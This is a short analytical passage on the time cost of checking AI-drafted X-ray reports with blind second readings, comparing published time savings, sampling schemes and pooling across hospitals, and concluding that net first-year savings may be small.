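Huang and colleagues report that drafts saved an average of 29.4 seconds per X-ray at Northwestern. Over 100,000 X-rays, that is 817 hours, all of which the review programme would use up. Given the margin of error in the Northwestern estimate, the saving could be anywhere from about 220 to 1,410 hours. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports a reader study in which AIRead saved 14.4 seconds per X-ray, which would be only 400 hours over the same number of X-rays.

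The department can reduce review time without giving up blind reading. If the second grader read only the cases where the first found a significant error, plus a random quarter of the rest, reviewing the random sample would take about 120 fewer hours. Software could save some grading time by comparing the texts, but automated checkers are not yet reliable enough to replace the blind reading.

Five similar hospitals using the same version could save more time by dividing the random sample between them, which would reduce each hospital's total from 820 hours to about 470. Each hospital would still need to monitor its own catch rate, which depends on its radiologists, and would have fewer local cases to do it with. A small hospital has the most to gain from sharing. With 10,000 drafts a year, it would save only about 80 hours, but it would need nearly as large a sample to measure the model's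 error rate on its own.

Some of this work is not really due to AI, because a department would need blind readings anyway to measure its radiologists' error rate accurately. But a hospital of this size that adopts drafts only to save time should expect to save little or no time overall in the first year if it checks them properly.
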